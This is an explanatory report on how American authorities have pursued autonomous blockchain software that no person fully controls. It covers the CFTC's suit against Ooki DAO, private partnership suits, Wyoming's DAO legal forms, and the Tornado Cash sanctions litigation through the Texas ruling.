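# Enforcement actions against autonomous software that no person fully controls

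## Code that runs without an operator, and what the law can act on

Some computer programs keep running whether or not anyone is in charge of them. The best-known examples are financial programs on public blockchains, the shared record-keeping networks behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ether. People use these programs to lend, trade and send money without a bank or broker, which is known as decentralized finance, or DeFi. Criminals use some of them to launder stolen funds. American authorities have responded with lawsuits, sanctions and prosecutions, but at least one target, the program Tornado Cash, kept working throughout. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) presents a similar difficulty once it holds money and nobody else has the password.

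Deposits in decentralised finance are large but hard to measure. The *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, puts them at $86.6 billion in May 2026, up from $46.9 billion three years earlier. Both figures come from an industry data site. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Illicit Finance Risk Assessment of Decentralized Finance* (2023) warned that such totals are unaudited and may count the same money twice.

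### Blockchains, keys and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can read or use it without asking permission. Operators called validators check new transactions and add them to the ledger. On Ethereum, the blockchain where Tornado Cash runs, validators must put up Ether, the network's currency, as collateral, and they can lose it if they add invalid transactions.

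A user keeps funds in a wallet, which has a public address and a private key. The address is like an account number and the key is like a password. Whoever has the key can move the money. The ledger shows addresses and amounts but no names, so an onlooker can follow every payment but can't tell who made it unless something links the address to a person.

Ethereum also has accounts that consist of a program, called a smart contract. The program is stored on the blockchain and runs only when someone sends it a transaction. Despite the name, a smart contract need not be a contract in law. The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruling on Tornado Cash, describes as an example a simple vendor program that gives a buyer a digital item once the buyer has sent Ether to a particular address.

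Many smart contracts are mutable, meaning that some person or group can still change, pause or replace them, usually with an administrator key. Depending on how the code was written, the key may let its holder adjust a fee, switch the program off, or move customers' money. The developers can also give up this power permanently, which makes the contract immutable. After that, in the Fifth Circuit's words, "no one can reclaim control over it". The judges contrasted such code with a vending machine, which its owner can always unplug.

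One reason to give up the key is that customers have grounds to fear its misuse. FATF (2026), announcing its report, pointed to two frauds, SafeMoon and Forsage, whose organizers secretly kept control of important functions and diverted users' money. A program that no one can alter is safe from that kind of theft, but no one can fix its bugs either. The U.S. Department of the Treasury noticed that some providers have another reason, which is the hope that a service without an operator will have no legal duties.

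A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a middle arrangement between having one key-holder and having none. It is a group that governs software or funds by votes recorded on a blockchain. Votes come with governance tokens, which people can usually buy and sell, so those with more money tend to have more influence. The rules vary considerably. At Uniswap, a large trading service, any token holder may vote, but only someone with the backing of at least 1 percent of all tokens may make a proposal. Some DAOs have code that carries out successful votes automatically, while others rely on a few people with administrator keys to do it by hand, and those people could presumably refuse.

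Most customers use smart contracts only through a front end, an ordinary website with a host and a domain name, which prepares the transaction for them. A front end can be merely convenient or nearly essential. The betting service Polymarket ran on smart contracts that people could in principle use directly, but as the U.S. Department of the Treasury explains, only the company's website identified which real-world event each bet was about.

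### A lending program in three stages

To see how people can gradually lose control of software, suppose a small company writes a lending program and puts it on Ethereum. Depositors send tokens into a common pool and earn interest. Borrowers take tokens out after locking up collateral worth more than the loan. If the price of the collateral falls too far, the program sells it and repays the pool. The company holds the administrator key and runs the website.

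When a company controls a lending program, a regulator who thinks the program breaks the law writes to the company. The company can pause the program with one transaction and take the website down the same afternoon. Legally, this is close to dealing with any other lender.

*A token vote is in charge.* The company now issues governance tokens, hands the administrator key to a smart contract that carries out the token holders' votes, and dissolves. Aave, a real lending platform, made a partial shift of this kind. According to *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, it began as the fairly centralized ETHLend and later gave token holders a say over upgrades and risk settings. To stop the invented program, someone must now make a proposal and win the vote. This can happen quickly. When the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 destabilized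 USDC, a token normally worth one dollar, the DAO behind the lending system MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion of it as collateral. Its members voted through emergency limits within 48 hours. But they had a strong interest in acting, and members would have a strong interest in voting no if a regulator asked them to close their own business.

The regulator may not have to persuade many people. Born and colleagues studied four DeFi services at two dates, November 2022 and May 2023, and found that the 100 largest holders had over 80 percent of the governance tokens in each. That figure probably overstates the power of individuals, since some large holders are exchanges keeping tokens for customers and others are the services' own treasuries. Most of the top voters were delegates, who cast votes on behalf of other holders, and the researchers could not identify around a third of the top voters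 even after tracing pseudonyms by hand. This makes enforcement harder, because a few people may well control a service without anyone outside knowing who they are.

*Nobody is in charge.* Finally, the token holders vote to give up the key. The program still takes deposits and makes loans. A court could order everyone who ever worked on it to stop it, but none of them could obey. If someone still runs the website, closing it would turn away casual customers, but anyone with the technical skill could still send transactions directly to the contract.

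Even at this stage, someone may still control part of the system. The lending program needs the value of the collateral, which comes from outside the blockchain through a data feed, or oracle. If one firm runs the feed, that firm can still cripple the lending. FATF lists power over an oracle among the possible signs of control, alongside administrator privileges, concentrated voting power and the receipt of fees. It also tells supervisors to be suspicious when a company transfers power to a DAO, because the founders may keep enough tokens to decide everything as before. The claim that nobody is in charge therefore has to hold for each part of a system, since someone may control what a contract depends on even when nobody controls the contract itself.

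FATF's categories for DeFi services don't quite match these stages. FATF sorts services first by whether anyone has "control or sufficient influence", and then by whether the authorities can find that person. The lending program under a token vote would fall within FATF's standards whether or not the authorities can find the big voters. But if those voters stay hidden and the rules cannot be enforced, FATF advises governments to treat the program, for practical purposes, as unregulated.

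### What an enforcer can act on

An agency that wants to do something about the lending program has four things it might act on.

- **A legal person to sue.** A lawsuit requires an individual, a company or a group that the law lets others sue, such as an unincorporated association, meaning people who act together for a common purpose without a registered legal form. In 2023 a federal judge held that one DAO, Ooki, was a "person" under commodities law.
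- **Property to block or seize.** This requires something that a person can own and in which the target has an interest, a test that Tornado Cash's immutable contracts failed before the Fifth Circuit.
- **Human conduct to punish.** A prosecution requires an identifiable human being who did what a law forbids, for most serious crimes with a guilty state of mind.
- **A point of control to order shut.** Such an order requires an identifiable person, within the authority's reach, who can still stop, change or block access to the software.

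Applied to the lending program, they come out roughly as follows.

| | Company in charge | Token vote in charge | Nobody in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | The company | The token holders, if a court accepts them as an association | Only people and firms around the program, such as a website operator |
| Property | The company's accounts and fees, and the program itself | The group's treasury, and perhaps the program | Users' own funds; the code has no owner |
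| Human conduct | Decisions of managers and staff | Proposing, voting, carrying out votes | What the authors did earlier, what users do now |
| Point of control | Administrator key, website | A winning vote, website | Website or data feed, if someone runs one |

The right-hand column has some entries, though fewer than the others, and official bodies differ on what duties remain there. The U.S. Department of the Treasury holds that American anti-money-laundering obligations depend on what a service does, so one that accepts and transmits customers' money has them however decentralized it is. FATF bases its standards on control, so a service over which no person has any influence falls outside them. The two positions are closer than they look, because Treasury also conceded that some services might fall outside the American definition of a financial institution, and recommended closing any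 such gap. Either way, a duty to check customers' identities achieves little by itself when nobody can change the program to add the check.

Regulators have so far done little even about DeFi services that someone controls. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey, 132 had not identified any DeFi service on their territory to which the standards apply, and only two had licensed or registered one.

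### Liability, deterrence and shutdown

Arguments about these cases often treat three separate questions as one: who is liable (who must pay or go to prison for what happened), who is deterred (whose behavior changes because of the case), and who can stop the software.

With an ordinary company, the firm that pays the fine is usually also the one that changes its conduct and can turn off its own machines. When no company runs the software, these outcomes can occur separately. A court might fine every token holder who voted in the lending DAO and collect the full amount, but if the key was already gone, the program would keep making loans. A web host might remove the front end on request, even though it had never been liable for anything. Convicting one programmer could deter a hundred others from writing similar code without affecting the code already on the blockchain. Each of these results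 would be a success of some kind for the enforcer, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that deposits are hard to link to withdrawals. Two months later the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier took up the objection that sanctions on software restrain free speech. In their early and influential essay, *Tornado Cash Is Not Free Speech. It's a Golem* (2022), they compared the program to the golem, a clay figure of Jewish legend that comes to life when someone writes the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. The golem does terrible things, and stops only when a rabbi rubs out one letter, which turns "truth" into "death".

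Ordinary words change the world only by persuading, informing or compelling people, whereas code acts directly because a computer automatically carries out its instructions. Farrell and Schneier compared such code to a golem, which "has no choice, because it is incapable of making choices". They accepted that some code is speech and did not want to ban DAOs, but asked whether the protection of speech should extend to a mindless thing that its makers had deliberately built not to respond to any later command.

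Farrell and Schneier worried mainly about deterrence. They recalled a 2014 talk by Gavin Wood, one of Ethereum's core developers, on what he called "allegality". Wood argued that companies such as PayPal have staff who can go to prison, whereas a service on a blockchain doesn't need an operator, and without one no court or police force can shut it down. Farrell and Schneier wrote that if judges accepted that such services were beyond regulation, anyone with an illegal business would have a strong incentive to turn it into a DAO "and then throw away the key". They added that this would be difficult in practice, since business rules are hard to translate into code without bugs or loopholes.

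Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, replied in *Tornado Cash is no "golem."* that the program is a tool for privacy and free speech and that Farrell and Schneier's essay wrongly treated it as an autonomous actor. The reply has a point about the mechanics. A golem moves by itself, while a smart contract runs only when a person sends it a transaction, so every use involves somebody's conduct. But unlike most tools, this one has no owner who can lock it away. The legend also fits badly with the essay's conclusion that DAOs need regulation as the golem needed its rabbi. The rabbi could stop the golem by rubbing out a letter, but nobody can alter an immutable contract, so a government has to act on the people who use the program or help others reach it.

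## The Ooki DAO case: suing a group of token holders

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American markets in futures and similar bets on prices, sued Ooki DAO. The DAO had no address, officers or lawyer, and nobody answered the suit on its behalf. The CFTC won nine months later, after persuading William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, that people who govern software with tokens can be sued as a group and that the agency could deliver the lawsuit through a website's help chat.

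### From a company to a DAO

The business began as an ordinary company, bZeroX LLC, founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. From June 2019 it ran the bZx Protocol, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that let customers bet with borrowed money on the price of one cryptocurrency against another. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2022), which records the agency's settlement with the founders, includes the example of a trader who expects Ether to rise against DAI, a token pegged to the dollar. The trader puts up some Ether as collateral. The contract borrows DAI from a pool that other users have funded, exchanges it for more Ether and locks that Ether away. The trader gets a token worth five times any rise in Ether's price against DAI. If the price falls, the contract keeps as much of the collateral as it needs to cover the loss.

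American law lets firms offer leveraged bets like this to the general public only on a registered exchange. Firms that take the orders must also register and verify their customers' identities. bZeroX did none of this, and its website advertised the lack of identity checks as an advantage.

Only Bean and Kistner held the administrator keys, which they used several times to pause trading and withdrawals after alleged thefts. The company said it collected roughly $550,000 in fees up to August 2021.

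That month bZeroX transferred the protocol and its keys to a new body, the bZx DAO, which renamed itself Ooki DAO in December. Kistner said on a public call that the move would make the business "future-proof", because when regulators asked the founders to comply, they could do nothing since "we've given it all to the community". The CFTC took this as evidence that the founders expected a DAO to put the software beyond the law's reach.

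Little else changed. Any token holder could make a proposal in an online forum. If it had support, members held a non-binding "snapshot vote" and then a binding vote on the blockchain, and people the DAO had authorized carried out the result. Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens and worked on the project, made one of the first proposals, which was to spend treasury money on marketing, development and legal costs. The protocol kept charging fees, which now went into the DAO's treasury.

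On September 22, 2022, the CFTC (2022) announced a settlement with bZeroX and its founders and a lawsuit against Ooki DAO. The company and its founders agreed to pay $250,000 without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The founders also promised to take no further part in the DAO, including by voting their tokens. The lawsuit accused the DAO of the same violations as bZeroX.

The settlement made the founders liable on two grounds. They were liable for the period before the transfer because they had controlled the company, which is a routine basis for a CFTC case. For the period afterwards, they were liable as members of the DAO, and the agency counted anyone who had voted with their tokens as a member. Most of the later controversy concerned the second ground, since thousands of people who had no role in founding a DAO may vote in it.

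### Service by help chat

A lawsuit cannot go ahead until the plaintiff formally delivers the papers to the defendant, a step called service. The CFTC had nobody to hand them to, so it put them into the help chat on Ooki's website and posted a notice in the DAO's forum. The DeFi Education Fund (2022) described the chat as a pop-up box that visitors opened by clicking an icon. On October 3 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) approved this method of service in a one-page order.

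Four outside groups then objected as amici, or "friends of the court", who may argue about a case without being parties to it. They were LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers; the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group; and two investment firms with money in the industry, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Their briefs overlapped, but they made roughly these arguments:

- A DAO is a technology, so suing one is like trying to hold the internet liable.
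- Even if people are involved, they aren't an association, because different people vote on different questions with different aims.
- A message in a chat box was unlikely to reach the token holders who might end up paying. The CFTC had already found two of them, Bean and Kistner, and should have looked for more.
- The CFTC had designed the suit to end in a default, with no defendant present to contest the agency's legal theory.

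Paradigm (2022) wrote that someone who had voted on a single proposal "could be left holding the bag" for everything the DAO owed.

The CFTC defended its service of the complaint mostly with facts. Its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) pointed out that the DAO's official Twitter account had publicly acknowledged the complaint within a week. Members had opened a forum thread on how to respond and held a snapshot vote about it, and the DAO's Telegram channel contained at least 49 messages on the subject. The agency also argued that it didn't need to find more members and serve them individually, because it had sued only the DAO.

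At a hearing in December, the CFTC mentioned for the first time that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Orrick told the agency to serve them as well. Willkie's *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023) dates this instruction to December 13. A week later, Orrick rejected the amici's objections in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022).

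Orrick's reasoning on service was fairly conventional. When none of the usual methods will work, California lets a judge approve any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". Federal courts had allowed service by email since at least 2002, when an appeals court approved it against a business that had chosen to be reachable only by email. Ooki DAO had likewise made itself reachable only online. And because forum discussions led to votes, at least some token holders must have been reading the forum. Orrick called the extra service on the founders a "belt-and-suspenders" measure.

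The DAO had in effect supplied the evidence against itself by discussing the lawsuit in public. A group that had no website or forum and did not discuss the suit publicly would be harder to serve. Orrick repeatedly limited his conclusions to the facts of this case.

### From "association" to "person"

The Commodity Exchange Act, the law that the CFTC enforces, applies to any "person", which Congress defined to include individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. Ooki DAO had never incorporated, so the CFTC argued that it was an association. The Act doesn't define "association", so the agency relied on the general law of unincorporated associations, including a case about a darts league. That law had developed around clubs, churches and small businesses that never filed any paperwork.

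Under California law, an unincorporated association is a group of two or more people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. The group must also act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognize it. Orrick considered each requirement in turn.

The token holders were a group of people who had consented to join, because nobody had to hold a token, and anyone who didn't want a say in running the protocol could sell their tokens or give them away. The amici had argued that people who vote against each other don't have a common purpose. Orrick replied that their common purpose was governing the DAO, and that a person who votes no or abstains is still taking part in governing it.

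Andreessen Horowitz had argued that an association must have a "lawful" purpose, citing California cases in which street gangs did not qualify. Orrick thought the comparison was poor because running a trading platform is legal for those who follow the rules, even if this one had broken them. On fairness, he noted that the protocol was operating unregistered and that "someone must be responsible".

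The remark about fairness is the weakest part of the argument. It is reasonable when a group is plainly running a business, but it depends on someone running every unregistered protocol, which is doubtful for immutable contracts.

Orrick could make the assumption here because the DAO held the protocol's administrator keys. The founders had controlled the protocol through these keys, then passed them to the DAO, whose members voted on how to use them. Orrick wrote that the CFTC could have sued the company for what it did with the keys, so it could sue the DAO for the same thing. The amici's comparison with the internet would have been a good one if the token holders had merely used the software. The agency's brief similarly distinguished the protocol, which was software, from the DAO, which was the organization of voters that controlled it.

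If bZeroX had destroyed the keys instead of transferring them, this reasoning would have been much weaker. Token holders might still have controlled a treasury and a website, and a court might have found on that basis that they formed an association. But the association would not have been operating the trading platform in the same sense, because it could not have changed or paused the software.

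In December 2022 Orrick decided only that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO and had served it properly. He left open whether the DAO could be liable under the Act. In *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine stressed that the ruling was preliminary but expected it to embolden the agency to sue other DAOs.

### The default judgment

No one came forward to defend Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* (2023) quotes Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto asset manager Grayscale, who gives a likely explanation. He says that anyone who appeared in court for the DAO would be identifying themselves as a member and might then be personally liable.

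On June 8, 2023, Orrick ruled for the agency in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). He now decided the question he had postponed, holding that the DAO was an unincorporated association under the Act and therefore a "person" that could violate it. He reasoned that the definitions of an unincorporated association were not limited to questions of service. He held the DAO liable for three violations: offering leveraged trades off a registered exchange, taking customers' orders without registering, and failing to check customers' identities. The statutory penalty was $214,514 for each violation, or $643,542 in total.

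Orrick also issued a permanent injunction against further violations and granted the CFTC's request to remove the DAO's website. According to The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023), the removal order applied to the DAO and to web hosts and domain registrars in the United States. The amici had opposed the request, but Orrick answered that the public reached the protocol through the website, and that taking it down "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect".

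This seems at odds with Orrick's reasoning about the keys. If token holders could pause trading, doing so was the direct way to obey the injunction. But someone would have had to propose a pause, and enough others vote for it, in a group whose members were avoiding the court. Orrick had established that the DAO controlled the software, but he had not identified anyone he could order to use that control. Courts in other cases have addressed orders to specific key-holders. Web hosts, by contrast, are companies with addresses, and they had no stake in the protocol.

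It is unclear whether the CFTC ever collected the penalty. The agency said it could enforce the judgment only against the DAO's assets, including its treasury, and spending from the treasury required a vote. A token holder who proposed paying the penalty would have been participating in the DAO in the way the agency said made people liable. Orrick had already questioned whether the CFTC could make holders pay individually.

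It is also unclear how long people went on using the contracts. Orrick accepted the agency's allegation that the platform was still operating in June 2023, nearly nine months after the suit began. Even without the website, users could have reached the contracts directly unless someone who controlled the keys intervened.

The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting", and its enforcement director, Ian McGinley, said it should be a "wake-up call" to anyone who thought a DAO was a way around the law. But a default judgment establishes less than a victory at trial, because the judge treats the plaintiff's factual allegations as true when the defendant doesn't appear. Orrick declined to adopt the detailed "findings of fact" that the CFTC had submitted. He cited the founders' settlement as an admission that the platform was unlawful, although they had settled without admitting anything.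 Nobody tested how many people voted, how much say they had, or whether the keys worked as the agency alleged. The judgment also didn't make any individual member liable.

The legal reasoning got more scrutiny than is usual in a default judgment, because four well-funded amici argued against it and Orrick answered them at length. But it is still one trial judge's view, which no appeals court reviewed and other judges are free to reject.

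### Should voters be liable?

One of the CFTC's commissioners had objected from the start. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2022) agreed that the founders should be penalized and that a DAO has to obey the law, but she rejected making people liable because they had voted.

Mersinger objected on legal and practical grounds. The Act provides three ways to hold one person responsible for another's violation: as the violator's principal, as someone who aided and abetted the violation, or as someone who controlled the violator. It does not include membership of an association. The settlement relied instead on a rule of partnership law that makes members of a profit-making association personally liable for its debts. Mersinger looked up the cases cited for this rule and found two contract disputes and a lawsuit over a broken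 leg. She thought these cases were a weak basis for penalties that only a government can impose.

Mersinger's practical objection was that the rule separates people arbitrarily. If two people hold the same tokens and the DAO votes once, on something unrelated to trading law, only the one who votes becomes liable for all the DAO's violations. Even a vote in favor of obeying the law would make a token holder liable. Mersinger wrote that the lesson for token holders was not to vote at all. She wanted the agency to consult the public and write a rule first. In the meantime, it could have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, since they had set up the DAO to continue a business they knew well and had kept promoting it.

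The CFTC's lawyers responded in their brief to the amici, who had quoted Commissioner Summer Mersinger's dissent. They called hers a "minority, nonbinding view" and said that the worry about voters' liability was hypothetical. They argued that a judgment against the DAO would not be a judgment against any member. To reach a member's own money, the CFTC would first have to try to collect from the DAO's treasury, then sue that member and win. In that suit, the member could argue that she had sold her tokens or had voted against the illegal conduct. The lawyers added that the DAO could have protected its members by registering as a company, but had chosen not to.

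This fairly answers the complaint that the lawsuit itself threatened ordinary voters, but not Mersinger's point about the settlement, in which the agency had already penalized two people partly for being voting members. They would have been liable on her theory too, so the disagreement made no difference to them. But the law firm Paul Hastings noted in *Voter Beware* that the settlement left the agency free to try its theory on other voters, and that no court had approved it.

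Orrick's view of membership was, if anything, broader than the agency's. He suggested that token holders who never vote are members too, since the purpose of holding a token is to be able to vote. That would remove the arbitrary line between voters and non-voters, but it would make every token holder a member.

Some evidence suggests that Mersinger was right about the effect on voting. On October 10, 2022, a proposal to set up a legal defense fund and block American users from Ooki failed with no votes for or against, according to a news report reproduced by Cryptonewz (2022). "Probably people are afraid to vote at the moment," a community member said. A second attempt had three votes in favor when the report appeared. Blocking American users would have partly met the CFTC's demands. Meanwhile, the agency was citing a snapshot vote held on October 10 as proof that the DAO knew about the lawsuit.

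One failed vote in a small DAO is weak evidence about DAOs in general, and members may have stayed away for other reasons. But low turnout could have serious consequences. Many DAOs require a minimum turnout, and the investment firm Haun Ventures warned in *New Rules for a New Thing* that if enough holders stopped voting, a protocol could become impossible to update, even to fix a security flaw. The firm invests in the industry and was arguing for gentler rules, but the mechanism is plausible. Penalties meant to make people take responsibility for software could leave nobody willing to govern it.

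The agency doesn't seem to have pursued the theory much further. Its later cases against DeFi services included actions against three companies, Opyn, Deridex and ZeroEx, in 2023 and a settlement with a fourth, Uniswap Labs, in 2024. Mersinger (2023) dissented again in the 2023 cases, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*.

### Private suits and the law of partnership

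Private plaintiffs have more reason than a regulator to sue individual members, because they want their money back and the members may have more money than the DAO does. They usually argue that a DAO run for profit is a general partnership. People form a general partnership by carrying on a business together as co-owners, even if they do not intend to form one or know that they have. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts, so a creditor may demand the full amount from the richest partner.

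The first important ruling concerned the same protocol. In November 2021 a thief tricked a bZx developer into giving up access to his keys and stole about $55 million. Users who had lost money sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, and the defendants included the founders and two investment firms that held governance tokens. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let the main claim proceed. He reasoned that the token holders were plausibly partners because they could govern the protocol and vote to share out the treasury.

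*Samuels v. Lido DAO* involved a far larger DAO than Ooki. Lido lets people pool their Ether to earn the rewards that Ethereum pays validators. Andrew Samuels, who had bought Lido's governance tokens on an exchange and lost money, sued the DAO and four of its investors, claiming that the tokens were securities that should have been registered. In November 2024 another federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, found it plausible that Lido DAO was a general partnership. He kept three of the investors in the case because the complaint described them as taking a real part in running the DAO, and dismissed the fourth because the complaint did not describe it that way. Two of the three were Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which had argued in the Ooki case that a DAO was not an association at all.

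Both judges were deciding only whether the complaints could go forward, so neither found that anyone was a partner. Under the San Diego ruling, any holder of a governance token could be one. Chhabria looked at what each investor did, which is closer to Mersinger's preference for judging people by their conduct. Someone who holds a few dollars' worth of tokens and has never voted could therefore be a partner under the San Diego ruling but might not be under Chhabria's.

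### Legal forms for DAOs

A DAO can avoid most of this by taking a legal form that separates its debts from its members' own money. Vermont created a type of company for blockchain businesses in 2018. Wyoming passed a law for DAOs in 2021, and Tennessee and Utah later passed their own.

Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as a limited liability company. Its members can lose what they put in, but they don't owe the company's debts merely because they belong to it. In return, the DAO must file public documents and keep a registered agent in the state to accept legal papers. If Ooki DAO had registered, the CFTC could have served that agent instead of using the chat box, and the voter Paradigm described, who voted on a single proposal, would have had little to fear from the DAO's creditors.

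In 2024 Wyoming added a second option that suits large, loose groups better, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA is a legal entity separate from its members, who must number at least 100 and can remain pseudonymous. It can run a business, earn money and pay members reasonably for their work, but it can't pay dividends. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025. The ban on dividends would be a serious drawback for some DAOs. Ooki distributed revenue to its members, and the CFTC relied on this in the bZeroX settlement when it classed the DAO as a profit-making association, whose members are personally liable.

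These forms protect members from the group's debts but not from liability for their own conduct. bZeroX was a limited liability company, and its founders still had to pay because the Act makes people who control a violator liable. It also covers those who knowingly help one. A legal form therefore protects ordinary voters most and organizers least, which is roughly the result Mersinger wanted.

Wyoming's 2021 law allows a DAO to register as a company managed by its smart contracts, but only if someone can still update them. A DAO that gave up its keys and is managed by an immutable contract could not register this way.

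## The Tornado Cash sanctions: can a government blacklist code?

The CFTC could treat Ooki DAO as the operator of a trading platform because the DAO held the platform's administrator keys. Tornado Cash had a DAO too, but its developers gave up control of the main contracts before they created it, so they had no keys to those contracts to hand over. The US Treasury put Tornado Cash itself on its sanctions list instead of suing the DAO. Some users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that American sanctions law doesn't cover software that nobody can own.

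### How Tornado Cash worked

A group of developers, including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, put Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019. Its core was a set of contracts called pools, each for a particular currency and amount. In the Fifth Circuit's example, a user sends 100 Ether to a pool and receives a password. Anyone who has the password can later withdraw 100 Ether to a different address. The blockchain records the deposit and the withdrawal but not the connection between them. An onlooker can easily infer that connection if the pool has only one user, but will struggle to if it has thousands.

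At first the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they gave up this power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable.

The developers then announced a DAO and a governance token, TORN. Holders could vote on new projects and some optional features, but they couldn't change the pools. To vote, they had to lock their tokens in a separate contract, and most never did.

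Some contracts stayed mutable, including the relayer registry. Every withdrawal costs a network fee, and a user who pays it from her own funds may reveal who she is. A relayer is an outsider who pays the fee for her and keeps a small part of the withdrawal. On most withdrawals made through a relayer, the registry charged the relayer a further fee and paid it to people who had locked their TORN. Relayers were optional, but almost 84 percent of transactions involved one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order* (2023), the first ruling in the users' case. The registry fee mattered in court because it was the Treasury's best evidence that anyone had a financial stake in Tornado Cash.

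### The designation and its replacement

The Treasury announced its first sanctions against Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. They covered the website tornado.cash, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. According to the U.S. Treasury (2022), people had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million from a March 2022 theft by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group that works for the North Korean government. The Treasury also cited two smaller thefts, one of which had happened six days before the announcement.

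The three thefts account for about $560 million of the $7 billion, or 8 percent, and the announcement doesn't explain the rest. Some people had lawful reasons to use a mixer. Tyler Almeida, one of the users who sued, had donated to the Ukrainian war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. But nobody in the case denied that North Korea had used Tornado Cash on a large scale.

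The designation barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash or any of its property. Those who already had money in a pool needed a Treasury license to withdraw it. Americans could still read, discuss and teach the code, as long as they didn't use it to move money.

The Treasury had already sanctioned a mixer, Blender.io, in May 2022. But *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the Tornado Cash action as the first designation of a "non-entity software protocol". That was a legal weakness, because the sanctions laws apply to foreign people and organizations and to what they own.

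In November the Treasury withdrew the designation and issued a new one on the same day, after what the law firm Bracewell (2024) called "significant industry and political criticism". The Treasury had originally sanctioned Tornado Cash for materially assisting foreign cybercrime, and it now added that Tornado Cash had materially assisted the government of North Korea. It also took care to describe an organization, which its announcement, *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022), calls "an entity that provides virtual currency mixing services" through smart contracts. Official guidance, reproduced in WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated 'Tornado Cash person'*, specified that the entity consisted of the DAO and the founders and other developers who had launched and promoted the service. The Treasury didn't sanction any of these people individually at that point.

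The Fifth Circuit counted 53 addresses on the new list, while a judge in Florida counted 91. The Treasury's eventual removal notice lists 90 Ethereum addresses and the website, which suggests that the 53 were added to the original 37.

### What the Treasury had to show

The main law behind the sanctions is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It allows the President to block any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. A second law, on North Korea, also lets him block the property of people who help that country. Presidents have delegated these powers to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

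When the Treasury sanctions a foreign arms dealer and blocks his New York apartment, the law is easy to apply. The dealer is a foreign national, the apartment is property, and he has an interest in it because he owns it. With Tornado Cash, all three points were open to dispute. The Treasury argued that the founders, developers and DAO together were a foreign entity, that the smart contracts were property, and that the entity had an interest in them because it profited from them. The users could win by defeating any one of these claims.

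Six plaintiffs, led by Joseph Van Loon, sued in Texas in September 2022. Van Loon wanted to run a blockchain service without exposing himself to attack. Three of the six said their Ether was stuck in a pool.

### A Texas judge upholds the sanctions

Robert Pitman, the federal judge in Austin, ruled for the Treasury on every point in August 2023.

Pitman first found that Tornado Cash was an entity. The Treasury's regulations count associations as entities, and he gave "association" its dictionary meaning, a group of people who have combined for a common purpose. The founders, developers and DAO had between them advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set the terms on which relayers earned money. The users objected that a person could hold TORN without having agreed to anything. Pitman compared such a person to a shareholder who never votes, whose lack of interest doesn't affect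 whether the company exists.

The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to prove. A company exists because somebody registered it, whatever its shareholders think, but an unregistered association exists only if people have in fact joined together. Pitman's test was also easier to meet than Orrick's in the Ooki case, which required mutual consent under California law. RUSI's *No Place to Hide*, a commentary from a British security think tank, pointed out that if the test stood, the Treasury could designate most DAOs without showing that their members had agreed to anything.

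Pitman again relied on the Treasury's regulations to decide that the smart contracts were property, since the regulations list "contracts of any nature whatsoever" as property. He held that a smart contract is a type of unilateral contract, in which one side makes an offer to everybody and a person accepts by doing something, such as finding a lost dog for a reward. The users had compared the software to a vending machine to show that it ran by itself. Pitman replied that a vending machine is also a standing offer to the public, and that Tornado Cash had advertised its service in much the same way.

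Pitman found that the DAO had an interest in the relayer fees. The regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and the DAO received a steady income in TORN from most withdrawals. He relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court ruled that Hamas had an interest in the funds of the Holy Land Foundation, an American charity, because the charity raised money for it.

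Pitman deferred heavily to the Treasury throughout. He wrote that in matters of national security, an agency's application of its own regulations must stand unless it is "plainly inconsistent" with them. This deference mattered more than any single argument about smart contracts, because several of the Treasury's readings were possible but not the most natural.

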